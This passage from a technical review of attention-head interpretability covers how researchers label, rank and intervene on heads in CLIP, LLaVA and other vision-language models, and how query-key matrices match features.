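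The overlap of eight in ten may not generalise to settings that have less in common. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by attention to a target region under twelve combinations of settings. Rankings from two halves of the same data shared 96–99 of the top 100 heads. The median number shared was 84 when the source of the pictures changed, 55 when the type of question changed, and 49 when attention was read from different positions. Yu and Ananiadou kept the question and the position fixed and changed only whether the fact was given in a sentence or a photograph, which favours a high overlap. Studies of other models and tasks have found lower overlaps between text and images.

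Kadir and Sonntag also blocked the chosen heads from seeing the image during multiple-choice questions. Heads selected by attention from the question's words mattered more than random heads in the same layers, but heads selected by attention from the last position did not. This agrees with the finding that much of the matching happens at the question's words. It isn't direct evidence against Yu and Ananiadou's heads, because they selected heads by their effect on the answer, and because a multiple-choice prompt favours the route through the text.

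### A tool that highlights patches

Yu and Ananiadou turned their position score into a tool for LLaVA. Given a picture and a question, the tool returns the predicted word, the ten most important heads and two heat maps of the picture, one showing log-probability increase and the other average attention. It takes less than two seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, because it runs the model only once.

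They use the heat map to explain why LLaVA wrongly answered "Red" when asked for the colour of the left bottle in a picture with two bottles. The map was brightest at the bottom of the left bottle, and they infer that the model interpreted "left" correctly but took in too few patches to get the colour right. The map is decent evidence that LLaVA did not simply use the wrong bottle. The explanation about too few patches is a guess, because they did not make the heads attend to the rest of the bottle and check whether the answer changed.

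Yu and Ananiadou claim that their maps are easier to interpret than average attention, and their evidence is again a set of examples. Average attention is also a weak baseline. Ben Melech Stan and Aflalo (2024) had already presented *LVLM-Interpret*, an interactive tool for examining vision-language models. Yu and Ananiadou note that it also offers relevancy maps and causal explanations, but they compare their maps only with average attention.

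Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, tested a newer method of this type with measurements instead of examples. For each word the model generates, they estimate how far the word's logit would fall if a head could not attend to certain patches. Call that set of patches R. Let Aⱼ be the head's attention to position j, Gⱼ the rate at which the logit rises with that attention, and Ḡ the average of G over all positions, weighted by attention. The estimated fall is

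Δ ≈ Σ Aⱼ (Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ Aⱼ)

where both sums run over R. Subtracting Ḡ and dividing by the remaining attention allow for the softmax, which hands the blocked weight to other positions. Suppose a head gives half its attention to a dog's patches, where G is 4, and half to text, where G is 0. Then Ḡ is 2 and the estimate is 0.5 × 2 / 0.5 = 2. That is exactly right here, because blocking the dog lowers the head's contribution from 2 to 0.

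The method keeps the heads with the highest scores and combines their maps of G into one picture. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads. Wahba and colleagues tested the method on six models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. Blocking the heads it selected affected the word more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria, and its maps matched the outlines of objects better than those from existing methods in most comparisons. The maps for "a" in phrases such as "a horse" highlighted the horse before the model had written the noun. Like log-probability increase, the score measures only a head's direct effect.

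## Heads that write colours, numbers and sentiments

The experiments so far start from a question and look for the heads that help a model answer it. Researchers can also start from an attribute, such as colour, and look for heads that write information about it regardless of the question. This tests the value-output half of Yu and Ananiadou's proposal without limiting the search to heads that support one right answer. It also works in image encoders, which don't receive questions.

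### Splitting an image vector into heads

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "An image of a zebra", and picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the picture's. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this shared vector space to describe the output of single heads in words.

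The image encoder adds one extra position to the patches, the class token. After the last layer, a matrix P turns the residual stream at that position into the image vector. The stream is a sum, so the image vector is a sum too, and a head's contribution from patch p is

cₚ = αₚ · (P O V hₚ)

The vector cₚ is the patch's weighted value-output vector, mapped into the shared space. Summing cₚ over all patches gives the head's total contribution to the image vector.

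Gandelsman and colleagues tested which parts of CLIP matter by replacing their direct contributions with averages over ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a version with 24 layers of 16 heads, doing this to every feed-forward part lowered accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the contributions of all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, so they studied the 64 heads in those four layers. The method measures only direct contributions, so earlier layers may still matter a great deal by shaping the input to the later heads.

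Grouping the contributions by patch instead of by head gives a heat map for any sentence. On 4,276 pictures with outlined objects, these maps assigned 75.2% of pixels correctly to object or background, compared with 65.7% for raw attention weights. Attention weights are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they don't depend on the class name.

### Labelling a head with phrases

The labelling algorithm, TextSpan, needs a head's contributions for many pictures and a pool of candidate phrases with their CLIP text vectors. It works as follows:

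1. Take the dot product of every phrase with every contribution, and choose the phrase whose dot products vary most from picture to picture.
2. Subtract the component along that phrase from all the contributions and all the other phrases.
3. Repeat with what is left, up to 60 times.

The subtraction keeps the algorithm from choosing "crimson" immediately after "red" unless "crimson" accounts for some further variation. These are some of the top phrases, with layers and heads numbered from 0:

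| Head | Attribute | Some of its top phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geographic location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3" |
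| Layer 20, head 0 | None | "Picture taken in Hungary", "Futuristic technological concept", "Playful siblings" |

Many heads have no clear role, as the last row illustrates. Even the clear ones are broader than their labels. The counting head covers both the number of things in a picture and pictures of numerals. Two heads in layer 21 also have colours and tones as their top five phrases, so colour isn't confined to one head.

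The pool of 3,498 phrases limits what the algorithm can find. ChatGPT wrote most of them from a general request, and Gandelsman and colleagues then asked it for more phrases of kinds they had already noticed, such as colours and letters. Heads that write a property missing from the pool will look incoherent.

Replacing each head's contribution with the part that its 60 phrases can express, and everything else with averages, gave an accuracy of 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. This small drop is weak evidence that the phrases describe the heads well. Each head's value-output matrix has rank 64, so the head's output can vary in only 64 independent directions, and 60 phrases cover nearly all of them. It is stronger evidence that ChatGPT's phrases gave higher accuracy than random vectors or common English words for every number of phrases from 10 to 60.

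An image encoder's query at the class token depends only on the image, so a colour head writes colour information whether or not the task requires it. Similarly, the heads in Pythia that promote a sport do so regardless of the question in the prompt. The value-output matrices determine which attribute a head writes, while attention determines only which patches that information comes from.

### Removing the heads that write about places

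Waterbirds is a test set of birds cut out and pasted onto other backgrounds, so some seabirds appear in a forest and some woodland birds on a lake. Models often classify the bird by its background. The usual measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

Gandelsman and colleagues read through the phrases, marked the heads that write about places, and replaced their direct contributions with averages. For comparison they did the same to ten random heads, five times, and kept the best result. These are the accuracies on the worst combination for three versions of CLIP, from smallest to largest:

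| Heads removed | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Place heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Ten random heads (best of five sets) | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |

This is good causal evidence for the labels in ViT-L-14, where the 25-point gain is far larger than the gain from the best random set. In the smallest model, the best random set achieved more than half of the gain, so the labels add less there.

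Discarding heads can help on other tasks too. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) reports an experiment that kept only 5% of the heads in two CLIP-like encoders and tested them on ten classification datasets. Heads chosen without knowledge of the task did unexpectedly well. Training a separate weight for every head sometimes almost doubled the original accuracy, which suggests the useful information was already in the image vector but other heads' contributions obscured it.

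### Encoders without a text partner

Most image encoders have no matching text encoder, so their heads' outputs can't be compared with phrases directly. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) maps these outputs into CLIP's space. It trains a linear map for each head and feed-forward part so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, because a map that stretched some directions could make a shape head look like a texture head.

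They tested the translation on DeiT, an encoder whose classifier provides its own vectors for ImageNet's classes. They labelled each part of the model twice with TextSpan, first with those vectors and then after translation. On average, 18.5% of the top ten class names were the same, compared with 8% when all parts shared one map. The test counts near misses as failures, but a match rate this low still means the translated labels are rough.

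Labelling each head with a single attribute worked poorly in these models, because a head often encodes several attributes and an attribute often needs several heads. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore score each part of the model on each attribute. They project the part's contribution and the complete image vector onto the space spanned by words for the attribute (such as "spotted", "striped" and "checkered" for pattern), then measure how strongly the two projections correlate across images.

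Using these scores, they removed the ten parts of each model that were most specific to location. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose in all six models, from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP, from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO and from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT, with smaller gains in the other three. They compared these figures only with the intact models. Since removing random heads added as much as ten points in Gandelsman and colleagues' test, part of the gain may not depend on which heads they removed.

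Training seems to affect how widely a model spreads its features. Removing the last few layers of CLIP or DINOv2 reduced accuracy to zero, but the four models trained on ImageNet reached zero only after losing more than half of their layers. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes the heads of an image transformer as "minimally specialized". In that experiment, contributions to the classification were hardly more concentrated in particular heads than in random groups of the same dimensions. This doesn't rule out colour heads, because a head can write only colour information while many others contribute just as much to the classification.

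Among versions of CLIP, larger models separate attributes more cleanly. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) used ChatGPT to name the common property of each head's TextSpan phrases, then scored how entangled the properties are. The two large models scored 0.34 and 0.36, and the four smaller ones between 0.44 and 0.54. *DeAR* (2026) measures each head's specialisation by the entropy of the attributes among its phrases. A head scores 0 if all its phrases concern one attribute, such as colour, and the score rises as the phrases spread over more attributes.

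### Attributes inside a single head

TextSpan gives each head a single list of phrases, although the head may write green for one picture and red for another. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes heads without using any pictures. It uses a singular value decomposition to split each head's value-output matrix into 64 pairs of directions. The head reads along the first direction in each pair and writes along the second, with a strength given by the pair's singular value. The paper then describes each writing direction with a few entries from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts.

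The two methods agree on several heads of the same CLIP model. For head 4 in layer 20, the weight-based method gives "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos", while TextSpan's top phrase is "Image with a pair of subjects". For head 7 in layer 22, both give winter scenes. For head 11 in layer 21, which TextSpan associates with places, one direction matches "surf culture" and "southern california". This agreement supports the labels because one method uses only the weights, the other uses the head's outputs on real pictures, and their word lists differ. The coherence of the ConceptNet lists is weaker evidence, because the algorithm favours entries that resemble the ones it has already chosen.

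Setting the singular values of background directions to zero raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing whole heads chosen by TextSpan gave 68.0%, so the finer edit gained only 2.6 points. Editing directions barely suppressed nudity and violence. Given an unsafe text query, CLIP retrieved the corresponding safe picture 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3%. Removing a direction may therefore not remove the concept, even if words match the direction well.

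Gentile and colleagues analyse only the value-output matrices and leave the query-key matrices to future work.

### Head Pursuit

A language model's output matrix has a vector for every word in its vocabulary, so describing its heads doesn't require translation into CLIP's space. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses these vectors as a dictionary to describe what a head writes over a whole dataset. Its algorithm, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, comes from signal processing, where engineers use it to approximate several signals at once with a few shared components.

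Let oᵢ be a head's output on example i, averaged over the tokens of the prompt, and let uⱼ be the output-matrix row for word j. The remainder rᵢ is the part of oᵢ that the chosen words don't yet explain, so at the start it equals oᵢ. Each round has three steps:

1. Choose the word with the largest total match to the remainders, Σᵢ |uⱼ · rᵢ|.
2. Refit all the words chosen so far, by finding the weights wᵢⱼ that minimise Σᵢ ‖oᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ uⱼ‖².
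3. Set the new remainders to rᵢ = oᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ uⱼ.

All examples share the same words, but each has its own weights. The published pseudocode leaves out the newest word when it refits, an error that Maiorca's thesis corrects.

In an invented example, the vectors are (1, 0) for "red", (0.8, 0.6) for "scarlet" and (0, 1) for "bright", and the head's outputs on four prompts are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). In the first round, "red" scores 12, "scarlet" 9.6 and "bright" 4, so the algorithm chooses "red". After refitting, only the second number of each output remains, either 1 or −1. "Bright" now scores 4, "scarlet" 2.4 and "red" 0, so the algorithm chooses "bright" next, although "scarlet" had the second-highest score in the first round. "Red" alone explains 36/40, or 90%, of the variance.

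Head Pursuit extends the logit lens to many examples and removes what each word explains before it chooses the next. With a single example, its first step chooses the word j with the largest |uⱼ · o|, where uⱼ · o is the logit that vocabulary projection gives to word j. The pursuit ignores the sign of the logit, so this is the top word of the logit lens unless some word has a negative logit of greater size.

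Basile and colleagues ran both methods on Mistral-7B, a language model with 1,024 heads, using trivia questions. For the logit lens, they recorded the top five words for each question and kept the most frequent ones:

| Head | Head Pursuit | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 24, head 20 | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| Layer 25, head 14 | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
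| Layer 30, head 28 | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

The pursuit lists are cleaner, with fewer repeats, but they are selected examples, so they don't show how many of the 1,024 heads have a topic this clear.

### From a word list to a ranking

To rank heads for an attribute, Basile and colleagues keep only the dictionary rows for words about it, such as country names. They run the algorithm on these rows, usually for 50 rounds, and score each head by the share of its variance that the words explain. If there are fewer words than rounds, the algorithm uses them all, so the order of selection doesn't matter and the score is the share of the head's variance that lies in the space the words span.

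This score doesn't use the correct answer, so it avoids the main selection bias of log-probability increase. A head that promotes many countries at random can therefore rank as high as one that promotes the correct country. The score is also relative to the head's own variance, so a head with a weak but purely colour-related output outranks one with a strong output that mixes colour and shape.

The word list affects the ranking in ways that can be hard to notice. Given a list of sentiment words for Gemma3, the algorithm initially selected heads that write individual letters, because the tokeniser splits some of those words into pieces. Basile and colleagues had to restrict the list to single-token words.

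The ranking also doesn't show why a head attended where it did. oᵢ already combines attention weights with value-output vectors, so a head that finds the object named in the question and a head that always reads the most colourful patch could get the same score. Park and colleagues found that what a head attends to can differ widely from what it writes.

### Flipping heads in a language model

Basile and colleagues tested their rankings by flipping the sign of a head's output. This changes the residual stream by twice as much as setting the output to zero. In the brown dog example, the head raised the probability of "brown" from 0.50 to 0.91. Zeroing its output would return the probability to 0.50, but flipping it would lower the probability to 0.09, because the flipped output would favour "white". A large drop in performance after flipping therefore shows that the head's output can control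 the answer, which is a weaker claim than that the model needs the head to produce it.

For each test they also flipped ten random sets of heads, with the same number from each layer and none from the chosen set. One random set isn't enough, because results can vary widely between sets. When Kadir and Sonntag steered a vision-language model by redirecting the attention of random heads, single sets drawn from the same layers scored anywhere between −0.34 and 0.84. Ten sets are clearly better, but even a result that beats all ten has a rank-based p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, so the main evidence is the size of the effects.

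The first test used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions in which just over 6% of the answers are countries. Basile and colleagues chose heads using the training questions and tested them on others. Flipping 8 heads, or 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered the score on country questions, while the score on other questions declined more gradually as they flipped more heads. Flipping random sets of heads had little effect. Flipping the heads that the logit lens ranked highest for country words lowered both scores equally, so those heads mattered for answering but weren't specific to countries. Some decline on the other questions is unsurprising even with well-chosen heads, because answering a question about a city or a war also draws on what the model knows about countries.

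The second test was on toxic language, for which nobody has a complete word list. Another language model extracted toxic words from Mistral's responses to two sets of provocative prompts, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET). Basile and colleagues used these words to choose heads, and a separate classifier counted toxic responses after flipping. The figures are percentages of the original count:

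| Prompts | Heads flipped | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP | 8 | 83% | 91% | 102% |
| RTP | 16 | 67% | 79% | 100% |
| RTP | 32 | 66% | 71% | 113% |
| TET | 8 | 83% | 81% | 97% |
| TET | 16 | 68% | 73% | 95% |
| TET | 32 | 49% | 68% | 95% |

Flipping 32 heads also reduced toxic words outside the list used to select the heads, to 72% of their original frequency on RTP and 56% on TET. The advantage over the logit lens is small except with 32 heads on TET. Neither measure covers fluency, so these figures don't show whether the less toxic text was still well written.

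Maiorca suggests that the rise to 113% with random heads occurs because the random sets, which exclude the toxic heads by design, disrupt heads that make harmless text more likely. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### Digits, satellite pictures and traffic signs

Basile and colleagues scored heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model with Mistral-7B as its language backbone, by their outputs at the image patches. They used the class names of six datasets as word lists. The datasets cover digits (MNIST and SVHN), satellite and aerial images (EuroSAT and RESISC45), textures (DTD) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The model had to answer with the exact name of a class.

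Flipping the top 16 heads cut accuracy to 28% of its original value on MNIST, 25% on SVHN and 1% on GTSRB, but only to 82% on RESISC45 and 94% on DTD. With 32 heads, all six fell to 58% or less. They repeated the test on three more models. Each cell gives the accuracy left after flipping 32 chosen heads, followed by the median for 32 random heads:

| Model | MNIST | SVHN | EuroSAT | RESISC45 | DTD | GTSRB |
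|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 12% / 99% | 17% / 102% | 42% / 74% | 46% / 93% | 58% / 96% | 3% / 88% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0% / 100% | 6% / 99% | 57% / 89% | 55% / 97% | 49% / 94% | 6% / 100% |
| Gemma3-12B | 11% / 92% | 13% / 85% | 36% / 61% | 0% / 79% | 0% / 87% | 0% / 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% / 100% | 1% / 98% | 51% / 70% | 48% / 73% | 18% / 53% | 0% / 38% |

The digit results are strong in every model, since intervening on random heads barely lowers accuracy, while intervening on the chosen heads leaves it at 17% or less. The evidence is weaker for satellite pictures in Qwen, where random heads cause about half as much damage as the chosen ones. Gemma3 and Qwen have fewer heads than the LLaVA models, so 32 heads are a larger share of their total.

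The logit lens worked about as well as Head Pursuit on some datasets and failed on others. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, intervening on the 32 heads it selected reduced accuracy to 14% of the original on MNIST and 48% on RESISC45, close to Head Pursuit's figures, but on DTD accuracy stayed at 102% of the original.

It is less clear what the model loses when these heads are flipped. They were the best match for the class names, and an answer counts only if it is a class name, so flipping them could stop the model from writing "7" even if it still recognises a seven. The flip also applies at every position, including those in the text of the question. As future work, Basile and colleagues suggest flipping heads only at the image patches, which would help to separate recognising a digit from naming it.

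Basile and colleagues also compared the top 16 heads across datasets, using intersection over union. The two digit datasets shared many heads, and so did the two sets of overhead images. Intervening on heads chosen on one dataset of a pair also reduced performance on the other. For digits, some of this overlap comes from the method, since both datasets have the same ten classes and therefore much the same word list. More interestingly, intervening on the digit heads also caused large losses on traffic signs, which Basile and colleagues attribute to the numbers on the signs. If so, the same heads handle handwritten digits, house numbers and numbers on traffic signs.

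### Taking colour out of a caption, and adding it

For captions, Basile and colleagues used photographs from Flickr30k and lists of words for colour, sentiment and quantity. They measured how often such words appeared and how well the captions matched those written by people, using a standard score called CIDEr. Flipping 16 heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B had these effects, as percentages of the original values:

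| Attribute | Words left, Head Pursuit | Words left, logit lens | Words left, random | Caption score, Head Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 18% | 76% | 115% | 91% |
| Sentiment | 10% | 123% | 132% | 98% |
| Quantity | 10% | 108% | 103% | 83% |

Flipping the colour heads removed the word "pink" from a caption about a small dachshund in a pink sweater and left the rest unchanged. This is the best evidence that the chosen heads are specific to an attribute, because it shows that the model could still recognise the dog and the sweater and write a sentence about them. The quantity heads look less specific, since flipping them lowers the caption score more, though a caption that drops "two" also matches the human captions less well.

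Multiplying the outputs of the same 16 heads by 5 had the opposite effect. Colour words rose to 139% of their original number, quantity words to 150% and sentiment words to 497%, while the caption score stayed at 90% or more. In its caption, the dachshund became a black and brown dog. The added words can be inaccurate. When Basile and colleagues strengthened the quantity heads, a caption about two women walking dogs became one about three people walking two dogs.

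Results were similar in LLaVA-NeXT-13B, where flipping 16 heads left 9% of the colour words and 97% of the caption score. Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL tolerated fewer flipped heads. Flipping 8 left 33% of colour words in Gemma3 and 14% in Qwen, with caption scores above 90% in both. Flipping the chosen 32 heads in Gemma3 left colour words at 106%, while flipping random sets of 32 cut them to 27%. The random sets also cut the caption score to 25%, so the colour words disappeared because the captions as a whole had degraded.

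## What the query-key match compares

Yu and Ananiadou describe the query-key matrices as computing similarity, and the evidence so far fits that description. In Qwen, patching keys carried over the class of an example's sentence, and in LLaVA, attention fell when the question named a different animal. But these results show only that the match depends on the class or the animal. A head's arithmetic would also allow it to match things that are quite unlike each other.

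### A score for any pair of features

Before the division by √d, the match score between the reading position t and another position p is

(Q hₜ) · (K hₚ) = hₜᵀ M hₚ, where M = QᵀK

This is a bilinear form. The entry of M in row i and column j sets how much the score rises when position t has feature i and position p has feature j. Diagonal entries raise the score when both positions have the same feature, and off-diagonal entries raise it for a pair of different features.

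Suppose a patch's vector has only two numbers, the first for how strongly the patch shows an animal's face and the second for how strongly it shows an eye. A face patch is then (1, 0) and an eye patch is (0, 1). Take two heads whose queries and keys are single numbers, so that √d is 1. Both have the query matrix (2 0), which gives the face patch a query of 2. They differ only in their keys:

| Key matrix | M | Score, face to face | Score, face to eye | Attention from face to eye |
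|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2 0) | 4 in row 1, column 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.02 |
| (0 2) | 4 in row 1, column 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |

With the second key matrix, the face patch reads almost entirely from the eye, although the two vectors are perpendicular. Calling them similar because the face's query and the eye's key are both 2 would make every high-scoring pair similar by definition. The claim that a head matches similar positions is informative only if the two positions share something identifiable without the score, such as a class or a name.

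A measure of similarity should also give the same result in both directions. The second head's match doesn't, because the eye patch has a query of 0 and so has no preference for faces. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) measured this symmetry in many models by splitting M into a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2, and comparing their sizes. The second head in the example scores 0 because its two parts are equally large.

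Models that learn to fill in missing tokens from both sides, such as BERT, scored higher on symmetry than models that learn to predict the next token, such as GPT and Llama. The same difference appeared in vision and audio models. Saponati and colleagues attribute it to how the models are trained. When a model predicts each of two tokens from the other, the pair changes M in a nearly symmetric way, whereas next-token training always uses the earlier token as context for the later one. When they trained 12-layer models of both kinds from scratch, the next-token models learned matrices with almost no symmetry, and those in the middle layers were strongly antisymmetric.

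A symmetric matrix doesn't necessarily measure similarity, since one that pairs faces with eyes in both directions is symmetric too. But M's lack of symmetry in the next-token models that Yu and Ananiadou studied is good evidence that it isn't simply a measure of similarity there. Their two-tower comparison still holds, because the two towers can be different networks.

### Grouping or context in image encoders

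Researchers often describe attention in image encoders as grouping, where patches of one object read from each other. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) compared this with contextualisation, where a patch gets information about its surroundings by reading from other objects or the background. The study tested 16 image encoders from the original ViT, DeiT, CLIP, DINO, SimMIM and I-JEPA families.

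Their 2,001 pictures each show a group of similar objects and one that stands out. In every picture, they chose one patch on the odd object and one on the group, and measured what share of each patch's attention went to objects of its own kind, to the other kind and to the background. In most models, attention to the same kind dominated in early layers, while the other two shares grew in later ones. SimMIM, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels, attended more to the same kind in later layers, but no longer did so after further training on classification.

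This measure has two weaknesses. First, the shares aren't adjusted for area, so a head that spread its attention evenly over a picture with a large background would seem to be gathering context. Second, patches of the same object are usually close together, so a head that attends to nearby patches would look like a grouping head even if it ignored what the patches show. Yeh and colleagues found heads in the first two layers of another image encoder that attend to a patch's nearest neighbours on the left, right, top or bottom.

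Some heads do match patches that look alike. Yeh and colleagues showed the encoder artificial colour gradients and striped patterns, and found one head that matched patches by hue, one that matched them by brightness and one that matched stripes by angle and spacing. The colour and brightness matches held wherever the patches were in the picture, so the distance between patches can't explain them.

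Encoders also seem to represent which patches belong together. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a score of the form hᵢᵀ W hⱼ to decide whether two patches show the same object, and it was right more than 90% of the time. They report that this information guides attention and that removing it harms the model's performance. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) points out that a head already compares patches with a related score. The paper averages a head's score over both directions when looking for the same information, because belonging to the same object is symmetric and the query-key score need not be.

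The 90% figure doesn't show how strongly the result depends on distance. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) found that the probability of linking two patches of one object falls as they get farther apart, then levels off above zero. A weaker part of the signal doesn't fall with distance and depends on the kind of object, so it also links separate objects of the same kind. The pattern was about as strong in CLIP as in DINO, but MAE, another encoder, trained to fill in hidden parts of images, barely distinguished patches that belonged together from those that didn't.

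### Reading the matrix as pairs of directions

Attention shares can't show which features a head matches, so Pan and colleagues also took M itself apart with a singular value decomposition, the method that Gentile and colleagues applied to value-output matrices. It writes M as a sum of modes. Mode n has a query direction uₙ, a key direction vₙ and a strength σₙ, and the score becomes

hₜᵀ M hₚ = Σₙ σₙ (uₙ · hₜ)(vₙ · hₚ)

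A mode raises the score when the reading position's vector lies along uₙ and the other position's vector lies along vₙ. In the example above, each head has one mode of strength 4. The first head's two directions are both (1, 0), while the second head pairs (1, 0) with (0, 1). Unlike a query or a key on its own, the modes depend only on M. Reversing both directions of a mode leaves M unchanged, so each mode also raises the score when both vectors point the opposite way.

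The cosine between uₙ and vₙ shows whether a mode favours similar vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. Pan and colleagues averaged the cosines in each layer, giving stronger modes more weight. The average was high in early layers and fell in deeper ones, reaching 0 in the middle layers of some models.

It rose again in the last few layers of DINO, DeiT, the largest ViTs, and SimMIM before it was trained on classification. Pan and colleagues suggest that reconstructing hidden patches requires consistency between patches, whereas classification requires gathering different kinds of information from a scene. The best evidence for this is that SimMIM's late rise disappeared after classification training. I-JEPA fits less well, because it also learns without labels but its encoder shows no late rise. Pan and colleagues suggest that it behaves more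 like a classifier, and they found high cosines throughout the separate predictor that I-JEPA uses in training.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, saw the same general fall in a supervised ViT and in DINOv2. They also split each patch's vector into an average over all patches, a part that depends on the patch's position, and a remainder that holds its content. Matches between the content of two patches, or between the content of one and the position of another, accounted for most of the interaction, especially in deeper layers.

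#### What a low cosine means

A cosine near 0 is limited evidence of contextualisation. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the size of a standard ViT, are nearly perpendicular, so a low average is consistent with a head that pairs features regardless of similarity as well as one that specifically pairs dissimilar features. The cosine may also be low because the query and key directions encode the same property differently, as they do for sentence class in Qwen.

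High cosines can also be misleading, because patch vectors tend to point in broadly the same direction and even two random ones usually have a positive cosine. When Pan and colleagues used the typical cosine between random patches as a baseline, the trend remained but the preference for similar patches shrank.

Weighting modes by strength can also mislead. If all positions have the same value along vₙ, the mode adds the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it however large σₙ is. In *SVD-Attention*, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply a mode's strength by a measure of how much real inputs vary along its two directions. They used this score in seven models to find layers with many low-scoring modes. Removing those modes lowered F1, a measure of accuracy, by at most 1.75 points, while removing low-scoring modes from the same number of other layers lowered it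 by up to 50. Recomputing the cosines with these weights would show whether the trend holds for the modes that affect attention.

Pictures give more direct evidence of what the modes pair up. For each mode, Pan and colleagues found the ImageNet photographs with the strongest match and coloured the regions that lie along the query and key directions. These are some of the modes they describe in DINO:

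| Layer, head, mode | Region that reads | Region it reads from |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 1 | An animal's face | Its eyes, nose and mouth |
| 7, 2, 3 | The lower part of a car | Its upper part and wheels |
| 8, 9, 2 | A fish or another object in someone's hand | The person |
| 10, 9, 1 | A kettle | The background |

The fish mode is the clearest case against "similarity", since a fish and the person holding it have little in common except that they appear together. Pan and colleagues suggest that the mode adds the attribute "being held" to the fish, but they didn't examine the value matrices, so they can't say what the head writes. The pictures also show only the most extreme examples of each mode, not what it does in an ordinary photograph.

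To test the trend more systematically, they used a collection of pictures with outlined objects. For each mode, they took the five pictures with the strongest match and checked whether both directions picked out the same object. This happened more often in early layers than in late ones, though the models varied widely.

Language models also match unlike features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small four-layer model into simple pieces. One piece of the query matrices responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" and pairs with a piece of the key matrices to detect phrases such as "it is". The verb and pronoun match here because the verb often follows the pronoun.

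### Isolating one feature of a match

A singular value decomposition finds a matrix's strongest directions, which need not correspond to a property that a person would name. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a named property and find the part of the match that depends on it. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect many queries q. For each, take a key k⁺ that shares the property with the query and a key k⁻ that doesn't, keeping everything else the same as far as possible.
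2. Average the products q kᵀ over the matching pairs to get a matrix C⁺, and over the other pairs to get C⁻.
3. Subtract one from the other: ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻.
4. Apply a singular value decomposition to ΔC and keep enough directions to account for 99% of its squared size.

The number of directions kept is the property's rank. The left-hand vectors show where the property lies in the queries, and the right-hand vectors show where it lies in the keys.

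As an invented example, let z be 1 for animals and −1 for food, equally often. Suppose every query is (z, 3), every matching key is (z, 3) and every other key is (−z, 3). The off-diagonal entries average to 0, and the diagonal entries are 1 and 9 for C⁺, −1 and 9 for C⁻, and 2 and 0 for ΔC. The constant 3 produces the larger entry in both averages, but it adds 9 to every score and so never affects attention. The subtraction removes it and leaves one direction, so the property has rank 1.

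#### A head with known features

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on single heads that they trained on an artificial task. Each head receives 16 vectors, each containing one of ten labels and two hidden properties. Another vector, the selector, has the same two properties as one of the 16, and the head must return that vector's label. The selector and the 16 vectors encode the properties with different random matrices, so the matching vector doesn't resemble the selector, and the head has to learn how the two encodings correspond. Most of the heads reached 99% accuracy.

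The method recovered the true rank of both properties as long as the two ranks added up to less than the length of the head's keys, which was 8 or 16. With higher ranks, the head encoded both properties in shared dimensions, and the recovered ranks were wrong. Lee and colleagues call this sharing superposition, and they don't know how common it is in real models.

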